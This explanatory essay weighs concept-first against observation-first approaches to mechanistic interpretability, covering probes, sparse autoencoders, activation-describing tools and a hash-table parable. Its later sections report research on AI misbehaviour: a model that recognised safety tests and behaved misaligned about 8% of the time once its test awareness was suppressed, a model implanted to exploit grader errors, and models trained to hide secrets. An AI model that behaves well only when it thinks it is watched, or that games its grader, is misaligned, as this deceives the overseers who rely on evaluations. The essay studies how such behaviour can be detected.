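# Concepts First or Observation First: How Trained Neural Networks Should Be Studied

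## The dispute and the terms it uses

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems. Nobody writes the rules by which they work, and researchers disagree about how to discover those rules. Some take the *concept-first view* that key theoretical concepts, mostly of agency, abstraction and cognition, have to be developed before the study of what goes on inside a network, or at least largely apart from it. Others take the *observation-first view* and expect the concepts to emerge from measuring networks, interfering with them and revising rough ideas as results come in. Much of the argument takes place among people who work on AI safety. They want to be able to look inside a powerful system and see, for example, whether it is deceiving its users, and they have a limited number of researchers and years to learn how.

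### What a trained network is

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes for the words in a sentence, and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by other numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A layer that uses this rule computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input, h is the output, and W and b hold the numbers that the layer multiplies by and adds. Each entry of h is the output of one *neuron*. Current systems also use other kinds of steps, but these are all arithmetic too.

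The network's *weights* are the fixed numbers in W and b across all layers. Its *activations* are the numbers in h while it processes a particular input. Replacing a photograph of a car with one of a dog changes the activations but not the weights.

A *trained network* is one that got its weights from an optimisation process rather than from a person. The weights usually start out random. The process measures the error L on some examples, calculates for every weight w which way a small change would reduce L, replaces w by w − η·∂L/∂w (where η is a small step size), and repeats. A chatbot's weights come from a very large number of such rounds, most of them on text. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, an interpretability researcher, points out how odd it is that no one knows how to write a program that classifies images, yet people can train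 a network that in effect supplies one.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its exact output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will, yet they still call understanding "elusive". The weights give a complete description in terms of multiplications, but people want to know which properties of the input matter, how the network combines them, and what will happen on inputs that nobody has tried.

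Size makes this harder, since the largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, but it isn't the only difficulty. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which break numbers into waves. Although the researchers could read every weight from the start, they worked out the method only in retrospect.

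### What researchers can do to one

Trained networks are unusually convenient to study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021) lists ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record how every neuron responds to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. He can also read the strength of every connection. Colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network, so findings accumulate. For example, people who work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, all know unit 447 of layer 4c as a car detector. Researchers had to discover what that unit detects, because the file of weights doesn't label it.

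A team can look at every neuron in the early visual stages of InceptionV1 because there are only about 1,000 distinct ones, even on a generous count, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Olah also describes finding out what a neuron detects by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it until the neuron fires strongly. The neuron probably detects whatever appears in the resulting image, such as a whole dog's head or only an eye.

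Recording a network's activations shows what they correlate with. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from those activations. To find out whether a language model's activations encode that a noun is plural, a researcher collects activations for many nouns, labels them singular or plural, and fits a formula such as v·h + c that comes out positive for the plurals. Success is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but it does not show that the network uses it. Even the evidence of presence can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probes, without proper experimental design, seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations.

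To learn what part of a network does, researchers use an *intervention*, a deliberate change to activations or weights, and see what happens to the output. In one case that Olah recounts, researchers switched off certain neurons in an image generator and trees disappeared from its pictures. In another, researchers removed a feature from a game-playing system, which could then no longer detect one particular enemy but kept its other skills.

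Researchers can also study how a network changes during training. They save copies of the weights at intervals, a record neuroscientists don't have for a developing brain, and run all of these tests on each copy. This lets them find out when a structure appeared and compare that with when the network began to get new examples right.

### Terms for the contents and for the inquiry

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. One such explanation is that a language model continues the string "ABABA" with "B" because some of its components find an earlier "A" and others identify what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways people use the term. The strictest requires a causal claim, and the broadest covers all interpretability research on AI.

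Most researchers in this field want to find *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a combination of neurons that represents "God" in a network with only 512 neurons. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat features as entities that researchers have to posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, and say that features are generally not single neurons. One reason to look beyond single neurons is that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

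A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for addressing this difficulty. It rewrites the activations h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's come from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given input. For example, the activations from a sentence about a suspension bridge might be written as a sum of three or four dictionary items, one of which appears whenever a text mentions bridges. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the method assumes that features add up linearly and that only a few are active at once.

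Whether the dictionary items are the right parts to look for is a question about *ontology*, the set of categories into which an investigator, or a network, divides a subject. A researcher who describes a network neuron by neuron uses a different ontology from one who describes it by dictionary items. Some divisions may be more than a matter of taste. A *natural abstraction* is a summary of part of the world that many different learning systems would converge on using. John Wentworth's standard example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion so fast that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful to any person or system making predictions.

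*Agent foundations* is mainly mathematical and philosophical research into what agents, goals and optimisation are, regardless of what they are built from. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth gives the example problem of finding a function that could run on any low-level simulation of physics and report whether, and where, the simulation contains something that copies itself.

Two terms come from the philosophy of science. *Theory-laden observation* is observation whose content depends on concepts the observer already has; a radiologist sees a hairline fracture where a patient sees grey smudges. A *paradigm*, as the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the term, is the set of shared concepts, methods and standards within which a science works. Astronomers, for example, used Newtonian mechanics to calculate orbits and to decide which discrepancies needed explaining. According to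 Jang's summary in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Kuhn called a field that has not settled on a paradigm "pre-paradigmatic". Interpretability researchers often apply the word to their own field.

The term "concept-based interpretability" can be confused with the concept-first view. Sharkey and colleagues use it for work in which researchers propose a concept and then search the network for components that match. They contrast it with "reverse engineering", in which researchers split the network into components and then investigate what each one does. Searching for a match to "plural" is concept-based in their sense, but researchers can do it without holding the concept-first view, since the concept is an everyday one and the work consists of examining the network's insides.

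### Three separate claims

Arguments for the concept-first view tend not to distinguish between three claims. Evidence for one may not support another, so it helps to name them.

The discovery claim is that examining data from networks is a slow way to arrive at concepts nobody yet has, though it might eventually work. The way to test this claim is to compare where useful concepts came from in the past and how long each route took.

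The recognition claim holds that someone who lacks the concept of a structure cannot recognise that structure, even with all the data in front of them. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* illustrates this with an imaginary investigator who is measuring some quantity in a physical system. The reading goes up when the system is warmer and also when two separated gases mix, so the investigator concludes that the quantity must be polysemantic. The quantity is entropy, and the measurements are fine, but the investigator lacks the concept of entropy. A milder version of the claim would replace "cannot" with "probably will not".

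The priority claim is that researchers, money and time should therefore go to theory before the study of network internals.

The recognition claim, that nobody can recognise a structure without the concept, does not establish that research should put theory first. It requires the concept to come before the moment of recognition, which is different from coming before any experiment. A person might have picked up the concept the week before, from a puzzling measurement on the same network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theorists working alone would need twenty years to produce a certain concept, and that people experimenting on networks would stumble on it in eight. Putting theory first would then be the slower policy, even if the recognition claim were entirely true. If the two numbers were swapped, theory first would be the faster policy, and the recognition claim would be no more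 or less true.

So the argument needs further premises, at least three of them. One is about where concepts come from: the missing ones must not be obtainable, at comparable speed, from work on networks. This is the discovery claim again, and it needs its own defence, because concepts can also come from neighbouring sciences, from the gradual repair of rough ideas, or from results that refuse to fit. (The reading that went up when the gases mixed is a result of that last kind. A curious investigator might get somewhere with it.)

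The concepts-first position also requires that theorists be able to produce the right concept, and recognize it, without constantly consulting networks. A reader who replied at length to the essay *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) disputes this, arguing that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and that only experiment shows which part does. A second reader answers that many basic scientific concepts, including Turing machines, came out of philosophical or mathematical thinking.

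The remaining premise is about time, and it can support either side. Wentworth says that if powerful AI is close, he would hand some of the work to AI systems but mostly stay with foundations until very late, because humans will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from "slop". Someone with the same forecast could just as reasonably conclude that only methods that produce results within a year are worth funding. Even if all three premises hold, "first" could mean "before anything else" or only "a larger share than now", since a field with several hundred people can do more than one thing at once.

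The priority claim does not depend on the recognition claim. Wentworth supports it with a separate argument from engineering. He says trial and error works well mostly where a solid theory has already reduced the number of things to try.

### Who holds what

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, uses a parable about an alien computer to argue that anyone who wants to understand minds should study thinking rather than the physical traces it leaves in neurons or activations. He recommends starting with one's own thinking and altering it to see what changes. He accepts that studying the traces would succeed in the very long run, so he is asserting the discovery claim. He suggests replacing network data with another kind of data more than with pure theory.

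Wentworth argues that interpretability needs a theory of abstraction to be robust, meaning that it keeps working in situations its users did not test. Without such a theory, he thinks, researchers will impose categories of their own choosing on the network. He also says that finding the right categories requires studying the system itself, and one branch of his programme would train several networks on data from the physical world and check what their internal representations have in common.

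Alex Altair makes a narrower claim about agent foundations, the field he works in. He sees no use for experiments there, partly because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not yet exist. He adds in a footnote that experiments on present models can be useful in other parts of AI safety, which have different questions to answer. His position therefore gives no reason for interpretability research to wait.

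Dmitry Vaintrob replied directly to Benson-Tilsen in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, and reckons he agrees with about half of Benson-Tilsen's parable. He offers physics as a counterexample, a thoroughly alien system that people came to understand mostly by testing and refining rough models, without needing to find the deep concepts in a fixed order. He accepts that big ideas play a role but considers iteration more important.

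Some interpretability researchers treat their field as a natural science. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) recalls that microscopes led to cellular biology and proposes studying neural networks empirically, perhaps as biologists study organisms. It does not claim to have the concepts already. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish, warns that in a young field nobody knows which summary statistics to trust, and that numbers can hide the complexity being studied. A similar worry lies behind the recognition claim, but the essay treats it as a reason to observe more carefully.

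## What would count as understanding a trained network

Both camps say they want to understand networks, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Understanding a network could mean being able to predict what it will do, describe its parts, explain why it works, or change it in a useful way. Someone can have one of these abilities without another, just as a doctor in 1900 could relieve a headache with aspirin without knowing why it worked.

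Benson-Tilsen uses a calculator to distinguish prediction from explanation. Somebody could build a physics simulation detailed enough to predict everything the calculator does, including what happens after a wire breaks. The simulation would contain voltages and currents but no concept of addition. Benson-Tilsen concedes that its builder would need to know how to add in order to program it, but the builder could finish without noticing that the calculator adds. Someone who does notice can replace most of the simulation with "it adds", which covers all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

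Anyone with a network's weights already has the equivalent of this simulation, since they can use the weights to compute the exact output for any input. People usually want to predict something broader, such as whether a chatbot would ever explain how to forge a prescription, however the user worded the request. Running the network shows what it would do for only one wording at a time. An explanation might show what it would do for all of them, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to want one.

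### Tests and levels

Benson-Tilsen suggests other signs of understanding, none of which the simulation helps with. A person who understands a thing can rebuild it without access to the original, apply the idea in another setting, and explain it to someone else in a few paragraphs. For example, someone who understands addition could make an adding machine out of marbles and wooden tracks, see that an abacus does the same job, and teach a child to carry the one.

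Benson-Tilsen notices a loophole in the rebuilding test. A person can pass it by running an automated search that finds a working program, without learning anything about how the program works. Every trained network comes from a search of this kind. A company that lost its chatbot's weights could train a replacement on the same data without understanding chatbots any better. For networks, then, the test has to rule out training and require a person to write the program. This severe standard implies that nobody fully understands image classification, since, as Olah pointed out, no one knows how to write a program that does it.

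Explanations also differ in the kind of question they answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, use a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio outlined in 1982, usually known as Marr's levels. The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves, which for a calculator is addition. The *algorithmic* level concerns what representations the system uses and what steps it performs on them. A calculator represents the numbers in binary and adds them column by column, carrying where necessary. The *implementation* level concerns how physical parts, such as the calculator's transistors, carry out those steps. The marble machine could match the calculator on the first two levels without sharing any parts with it.

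The physics simulation and a list of parts both describe only the implementation level. Teaching addition in a few paragraphs requires the upper two levels. Applying the idea elsewhere requires an algorithm that a person can state without mentioning transistors. Rebuilding the calculator requires all three levels, although the builder can choose different parts. An explanation of why the calculator works connects the levels by showing how a particular group of transistors carries a one and why carrying gives the right total. Prediction can come from any level. Knowing that the calculator adds is the quickest way to predict a sum, but it doesn't help predict what happens when the battery runs low.

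In a trained network, the weights and activations correspond to the transistors. Knowing what the developers wanted the network to do is not enough to describe it at the computational level, because they only chose what to reward. A network trained to find cows in photographs might mostly detect grass, and would do well until somebody showed it a cow on a beach.

### A chip examined with the methods of neuroscience

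Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods of neuroscience could recover an explanation that connects these levels. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so they tested the methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip from the layout of its silicon up to the instructions it runs.

Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal. They had exact prediction, a complete map of the parts, and the freedom to alter any part, all of which neuroscientists dream of having.

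Neuroscientists often study a brain area by finding out what an animal can no longer do after damage to it. The equivalent here was to force one transistor permanently on and check whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. Jonas and Kording did this for every transistor. The damage made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two of the games in 200 cases and only one in 186. (The counts come to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

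Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from data like these, as a neuroscientist might, that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each transistor belongs to a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds binary digits. If a game fails without the transistor, the game needed that circuit while starting up. The failure reveals little about what the transistor does, and they doubt the result would carry over to other games.

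The other methods gave similarly plausible results:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. The five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
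- A statistical test of which regions influence which got some links right, but it missed the influence of the accumulator (which holds running results) on the registers (the chip's small internal stores) in *Pitfall*.
- A method that compresses all the activity into six underlying signals found some that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.

The last result is correct but doesn't explain how the processor processes information. Jonas and Kording conclude that the analyses found real structure in the data but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They could say so with confidence because they knew what a satisfying understanding of a processor looks like. An interpretability researcher who finds apparent structure in a language model's activations usually has no such understanding to compare it with.

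The study lists better theory alongside two other remedies, although one sentence seems to favour doing theory first. Better theories, according to the study, "could most obviously have helped", since someone who knew that processors have adders could have searched for one. But that search also depends on experiment, because the searcher would have to control what goes into one region of the chip and watch what comes out. The second remedy is an experiment that isolates a single computation, for example by controlling exactly which code the chip is running when a transistor fails. The third is data analysis that looks for hierarchy, meaning small circuits inside larger ones.

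More importantly, the study didn't compare the concepts-first and observation-first approaches. Jonas and Kording applied a set of standard analyses and evaluated the results. They didn't try to work out the chip's design from first principles, or follow up a surprising result and revise the idea behind it, as the observation-first view recommends. An investigator who didn't know about clocks, but noticed one signal alternating regularly through all three games, might have gone on to ask what happens when that signal stops. The study is strong evidence against reading an explanation straight off the output of standard methods, however complete the data, but weak evidence about which approach would have reached the explanation sooner.

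Researchers already routinely use one of the remedies on trained networks. Because they choose the inputs, they can feed in a string such as "ABABA" that exercises one computation and little else.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe another network's activations in ordinary English. If such a description is correct, its reader doesn't seem to need to turn numbers into ideas.

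Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models, meaning that they trained them further, to answer questions about activations. A researcher runs the model under study, records its activations, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions next to a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" If v is a recorded activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues its computation with

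h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula gives the inserted activation the same length as the one already there.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions the studied model had received, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third kind, the oracle had to reproduce the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

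Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In a game called Taboo, a model gives hints about a word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the network's internals. In a second game, in which the model follows hidden coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method 52%, but prompting the model in the right way worked better than either. With prompting methods included, the oracles came first or tied for first on three of the four tasks, although their training data contained no activations from fine-tuned models.

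Activation oracles also make things up and give vague answers. Even a correct answer can come from the wrong source. Suppose the studied model has just processed a paragraph about suspension bridges, and the oracle answers that the model is thinking about bridges. The oracle may have recovered the nearby words from the activations and inferred the answer from them, as anyone with the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and built a benchmark that tries to avoid it. They raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435 (zero means chance), mostly by using better training questions and feeding in activations from several layers, but their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

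Some earlier criticism was too harsh. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle scored 50%, which Bauer and colleagues traced to a tendency to answer "No". When they measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. On Taboo, a single answer from an oracle was right 46.6% of the time in their setup. They filtered out mistakes by keeping only the words on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed. Of these, 94.3% were right, but only about a fifth of the items remained.

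Anthropic's summary of the original work raises a deeper worry. A network may have encoded several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report "Irish", which would correctly describe the user but not the network.

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by using two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a passage of text z. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions recover. It reached between 0.6 and 0.8,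 where 1 would be perfect. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another language model had written.

The results are better than one might expect from that method. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Well before the reply began, the verbalizer's text kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers untranslated. In another case, the verbalizer's text at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference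 to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The verbalizer also invents details at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its statements about general themes are more reliable than its specifics, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check such claims against the passage, but they had to rely on indirect evidence for claims about what the model was thinking. For instance, mentions of being tested appeared more often in the verbalizer's output during safety tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often when they rewrote a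 test to look realistic.

If the description "The model is planning to rhyme with rabbit" is entirely correct, it lets a reader predict the next line and gives some help in changing it, but it wouldn't help anyone write a program that plans rhymes. It describes what a representation contains, which is part of the algorithmic level, but omits the algorithm's steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tool currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements.

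The sentence also relies on the reader's existing idea of planning. The Russian case is similar, because the researchers learned a surprising fact but needed no new concept to understand it.

A description in ordinary words can give people a new concept. They can learn a data structure from a textbook, for example, even if they have never met anything like it. But a textbook is written for readers who lack the idea, whereas the verbalizer's text only has to work for the reconstructor, which started as a copy of the same network and so began with its concepts. A vague allusion could be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation and still mean nothing to a person. So there is no particular reason to expect this training to produce text from which people can learn new concepts. They might still get new concepts from these tools indirectly, by reading thousands of descriptions and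 noticing that some never quite make sense.

### Usefulness as the measure of progress

Perhaps none of this matters if the tools work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks a goal that would make future AI safer, finds a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it (a *proxy task*), and tries the simplest methods first. It changed its approach partly because earlier results were disappointing. For example, the team attributes its slow progress with sparse autoencoders in 2024 to tracking an error score that nobody knew how to interpret.

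Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic compared its activations on two contrasting prompts, derived a direction that tracked awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that this partial understanding was enough.

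The subtraction was enough to show that the 0% was misleading. It is harder to say whether 8% is close to the rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and might have had other effects. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work. An explanation of how signs of a test lead the model to behave well would make the 8% much easier to interpret.

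Their position leaves more room for explanation than its name suggests, because a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, one team can train a hidden goal into a model and challenge another to find it, or a researcher can predict what an intervention will do before trying it. They also warn that any proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only statements like "I should lie now" would score very highly on a careless benchmark and miss real deception. They reject the idea that ambitious work should have its own standard of success, and want to judge it by results on tasks, like everything else.

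*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post written in reply, argues that this standard selects against understanding. Looking inside a network takes extra effort, and the results then have to beat methods that skip that effort, such as clever prompting. The work that survives is whatever beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the network works. The post says natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be invented.

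The selection argument is sound wherever the easiest way to score well teaches nothing, as with the tools that describe activations. Their scores on auditing tasks have risen while knowledge of the networks' algorithms has stayed about the same. But "both counts" goes too far, because one of these tools has produced a useful result by the pragmatic standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to an AI agent that was auditing a model with a deliberately implanted flaw. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Agents with the tool could identify this root cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Agents with sparse autoencoders did no better than agents without them.

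A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers who consider only plans likely to produce results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the uses of mechanics or evolution before Newton and Darwin had their theories. Someone else replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Both could be right if most progress is incremental but the few exceptions matter most. The disagreement would then be about how many people should look for the exceptions.

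In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons for trying to understand networks completely. The first is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, most worryingly when a model only pretends to be cooperative, and behavioural tests distinguish these processes slowly or not at all. He compares relying on such tests to debugging with print statements when a debugger would immediately show that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The second is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Knowing why a safety method works gives researchers a chance to see when it is about to stop working, which they would not have if they had found the method by trying settings until the problem went away.

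Gao agrees with Nanda and colleagues that a field needs measurable feedback, but he would measure whether explanations are faithful to the network. One test is to write an explanation of when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the network still performs as well. Another is to identify the few components that supposedly produce a behaviour, replace everything else with average values, and see whether the behaviour remains. He admits that every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, but he reports progress on weaker versions. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels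 and neurons. But it does this in small models trained specially to have few connections, and he only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

The first commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because reality is very detailed, AI systems absorb a lot of the detail, and no person can hold it all. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. If Gao settles for explanations that are merely more reliable than the alternatives, the commenter sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. The programmes would still differ, because Gao would count a faithful explanation that improves no task as progress, while Nanda and colleagues would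 want it to lead to a practical benefit.

Both programmes proceed without first having a theory of agency or abstraction, and someone who holds the concept-first view could make the same objection to both. Gao's first test requires someone to describe in words when a feature is active. If the network uses a category for which people have no concept, every explanation they try will fail, and the low score will look the same as that of a meaningless feature.

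## Whether structure can be recognised without already having the concept

If the recognition claim is right, more data would not help a researcher tell a meaningless feature from one that stands for something nobody has a concept of. Benson-Tilsen (2024) uses a parable about an alien computer to argue for a slightly weaker claim, that people can get a missing concept out of data like this, but so slowly that they should look for it elsewhere.

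### The alien computer argument

The parable is a dialogue about explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and can read its RAM, the memory that holds whatever a program is using at the moment. The computer's program relies on a data structure (a scheme for arranging information in memory) that no human knows. To make this easier to imagine, the speakers discuss Green, who faces a computer that uses a *hash table*. Every programmer knows this data structure, but Green has never heard of it or anything similar. The speakers look for advice that would speed Green up without giving the answer away and would also work for the explorers.

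The argument for the advice they settle on has four premises:

1. A computer's memory contains only a garbled image of the data structure that its program uses.
2. An investigator who lacks the concept of that structure does not know what to look for in the image.
3. An investigator who keeps only the ideas that soon improve predictions of the memory will throw away the ideas that lead to the concept.
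4. People reach the concept sooner by working on the problems that the structure solves.

So Green should leave the RAM alone and program a computer to do something demanding, such as running a large business, until he needs a hash table. The explorers can do the same, because they only need to know that the machine is a computer. As a hint, Benson-Tilsen adds that nobody ever decodes the alien machine, but in the year 3000 people have a name for its data structure, "J-trees". Humans invented J-trees themselves because they kept working with computers.

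To support the claim about garbling, he contrasts Michael Faraday's experiments with the study of a hash table in RAM. Faraday could handle magnets and wires and map the forces around them, so his experiments were close to what he wanted to understand. A hash table looks different when it holds different data, and it may sit in a different region of memory the next time. In some programming languages, its whole arrangement changes whenever the program restarts. On the third premise, he points out that general relativity explains a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but studying the orbit would have been a poor way to arrive at the theory.

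For someone who wants to understand minds, thinking corresponds to programming. Benson-Tilsen recommends thinking hard about real problems, observing how one does it, deliberately changing it, and deriving principles from what the changes reveal, much as someone understands car parts better after swapping them for others. When the other speaker asks whether he means introspection, he answers, "Yeah, sort of." He expects this kind of study to be difficult because many important features of human minds hardly ever vary, so people don't notice them.

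He concedes that ordinary science on brains would succeed in the very long run, though mostly as a side effect, just as someone who studied soccer accurately enough would eventually have to learn quantum mechanics. In the comments he says that an approach he calls "not a good way" to understand minds may still belong in a plan to finish in roughly 300 years, but not in roughly 30.

Applying the argument to trained networks requires assuming that what happens inside them is enough like human thinking for the study of one to reveal the other. Benson-Tilsen doesn't assume this about current language models. He says they aren't minds, which he counts as a separate reason to expect little from interpretability. His recommendation is therefore aimed at future systems, although his first three premises, if true, would also apply to present ones.

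### A hash table with eight slots

A hash table lets a program find an item without searching through all the others. The program does arithmetic on the item's key, an identifying number, and stores the item at the resulting location. To find the item again, it repeats the arithmetic and looks there.

Take a table with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and the rule

slot = (a × key mod 11) mod 8

where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. The number a is the *seed*, which the program picks at random from 1 to 10 each time it starts. If the slot already has something in it, a *collision*, the program moves on to the next free one.

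Suppose the program stores the keys 12, 20 and 35, in that order. With a = 1, key 12 leaves remainder 1 and goes into slot 1. Key 20 leaves 9, and 9 mod 8 is 1, so it collides with 12 and moves to slot 2. Key 35 leaves 2, but 20 is already in slot 2, so 35 moves to slot 3. With a = 3, the products are 36, 60 and 105, which leave remainders 3, 5 and 6, so there are no collisions.

| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
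|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | | 12 | 20 | 35 | | | | |
| a = 3 | | | | 12 | | 20 | 35 | |
| a = 4 | 35 | | | 20 | 12 | | | |

Someone who suspects a hash table knows what to check. With a = 1, she can ask the program for key 20 and watch which slots it reads. It finds 12 in slot 1, then finds 20 in slot 2 and stops. If she asks for key 9, which isn't in the table, the rule gives slot 1 again, and the program reads slots 1, 2 and 3 before the empty slot 4 ends the search. She also expects a restart to change the layout without causing any search to fail. She can work out the seed if she knows the form of the rule. If the first key, 12, is in slot 3, then a is 3. If it is in slot 1, a is either 1 or 9, and the position of 20 shows which.

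An investigator who lacks the concept and only looks for patterns in the stored numbers may notice that the keys ascend in the first two rows, which suggests a sorted list with gaps. The keys descend in the third row, but the sorted-list idea still has some predictive value, because the keys ascend for three of the ten seeds and random shuffling would produce that order only one time in six.

The correct idea, that the key determines the slot, does worse. Since 11 is prime, each of the three keys produces every remainder from 1 to 10 once as a goes from 1 to 10. Each key therefore has the same spread of starting slots: 1 and 2 come up twice, and the other six once. An investigator who pools data from many restarts will find that knowing the key does not help predict its starting slot. The idea is useful only together with a second one, that a hidden number changes at every restart. An investigator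 who keeps whatever improves prediction would favour the sorted list over this correct but incomplete idea, as expected from Benson-Tilsen's third premise.

With only ten seeds, a person could also list all the layouts of these keys and match any new layout against the list without learning why they occur. Real programs have far too many possible seeds for this to work.

### Meno's question and theory-laden observation

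The worry about not knowing what to look for goes back to Plato's dialogue *Meno*, in which Meno asks Socrates how he can search for the definition of virtue when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would know it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, which Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*: nobody can search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

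Socrates answers with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for a square of twice the area. The boy tries a side of four feet, which gives 16 square feet, and then three feet, which gives 9. After more questions, he agrees that using the diagonal of the first square as the side gives 8. Socrates concludes that the boy is remembering something from before his birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy understood the requirement before he had the answer, so he could tell that 16 and 9 were wrong. The dilemma works only if a person must know either everything or nothing about a thing.

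Green could also have a requirement of this kind, such as finding a rule for where the next key will go. But the requirement has to be a good one. The sorted list met the requirement "improves predictions of the memory" better than the correct idea did.

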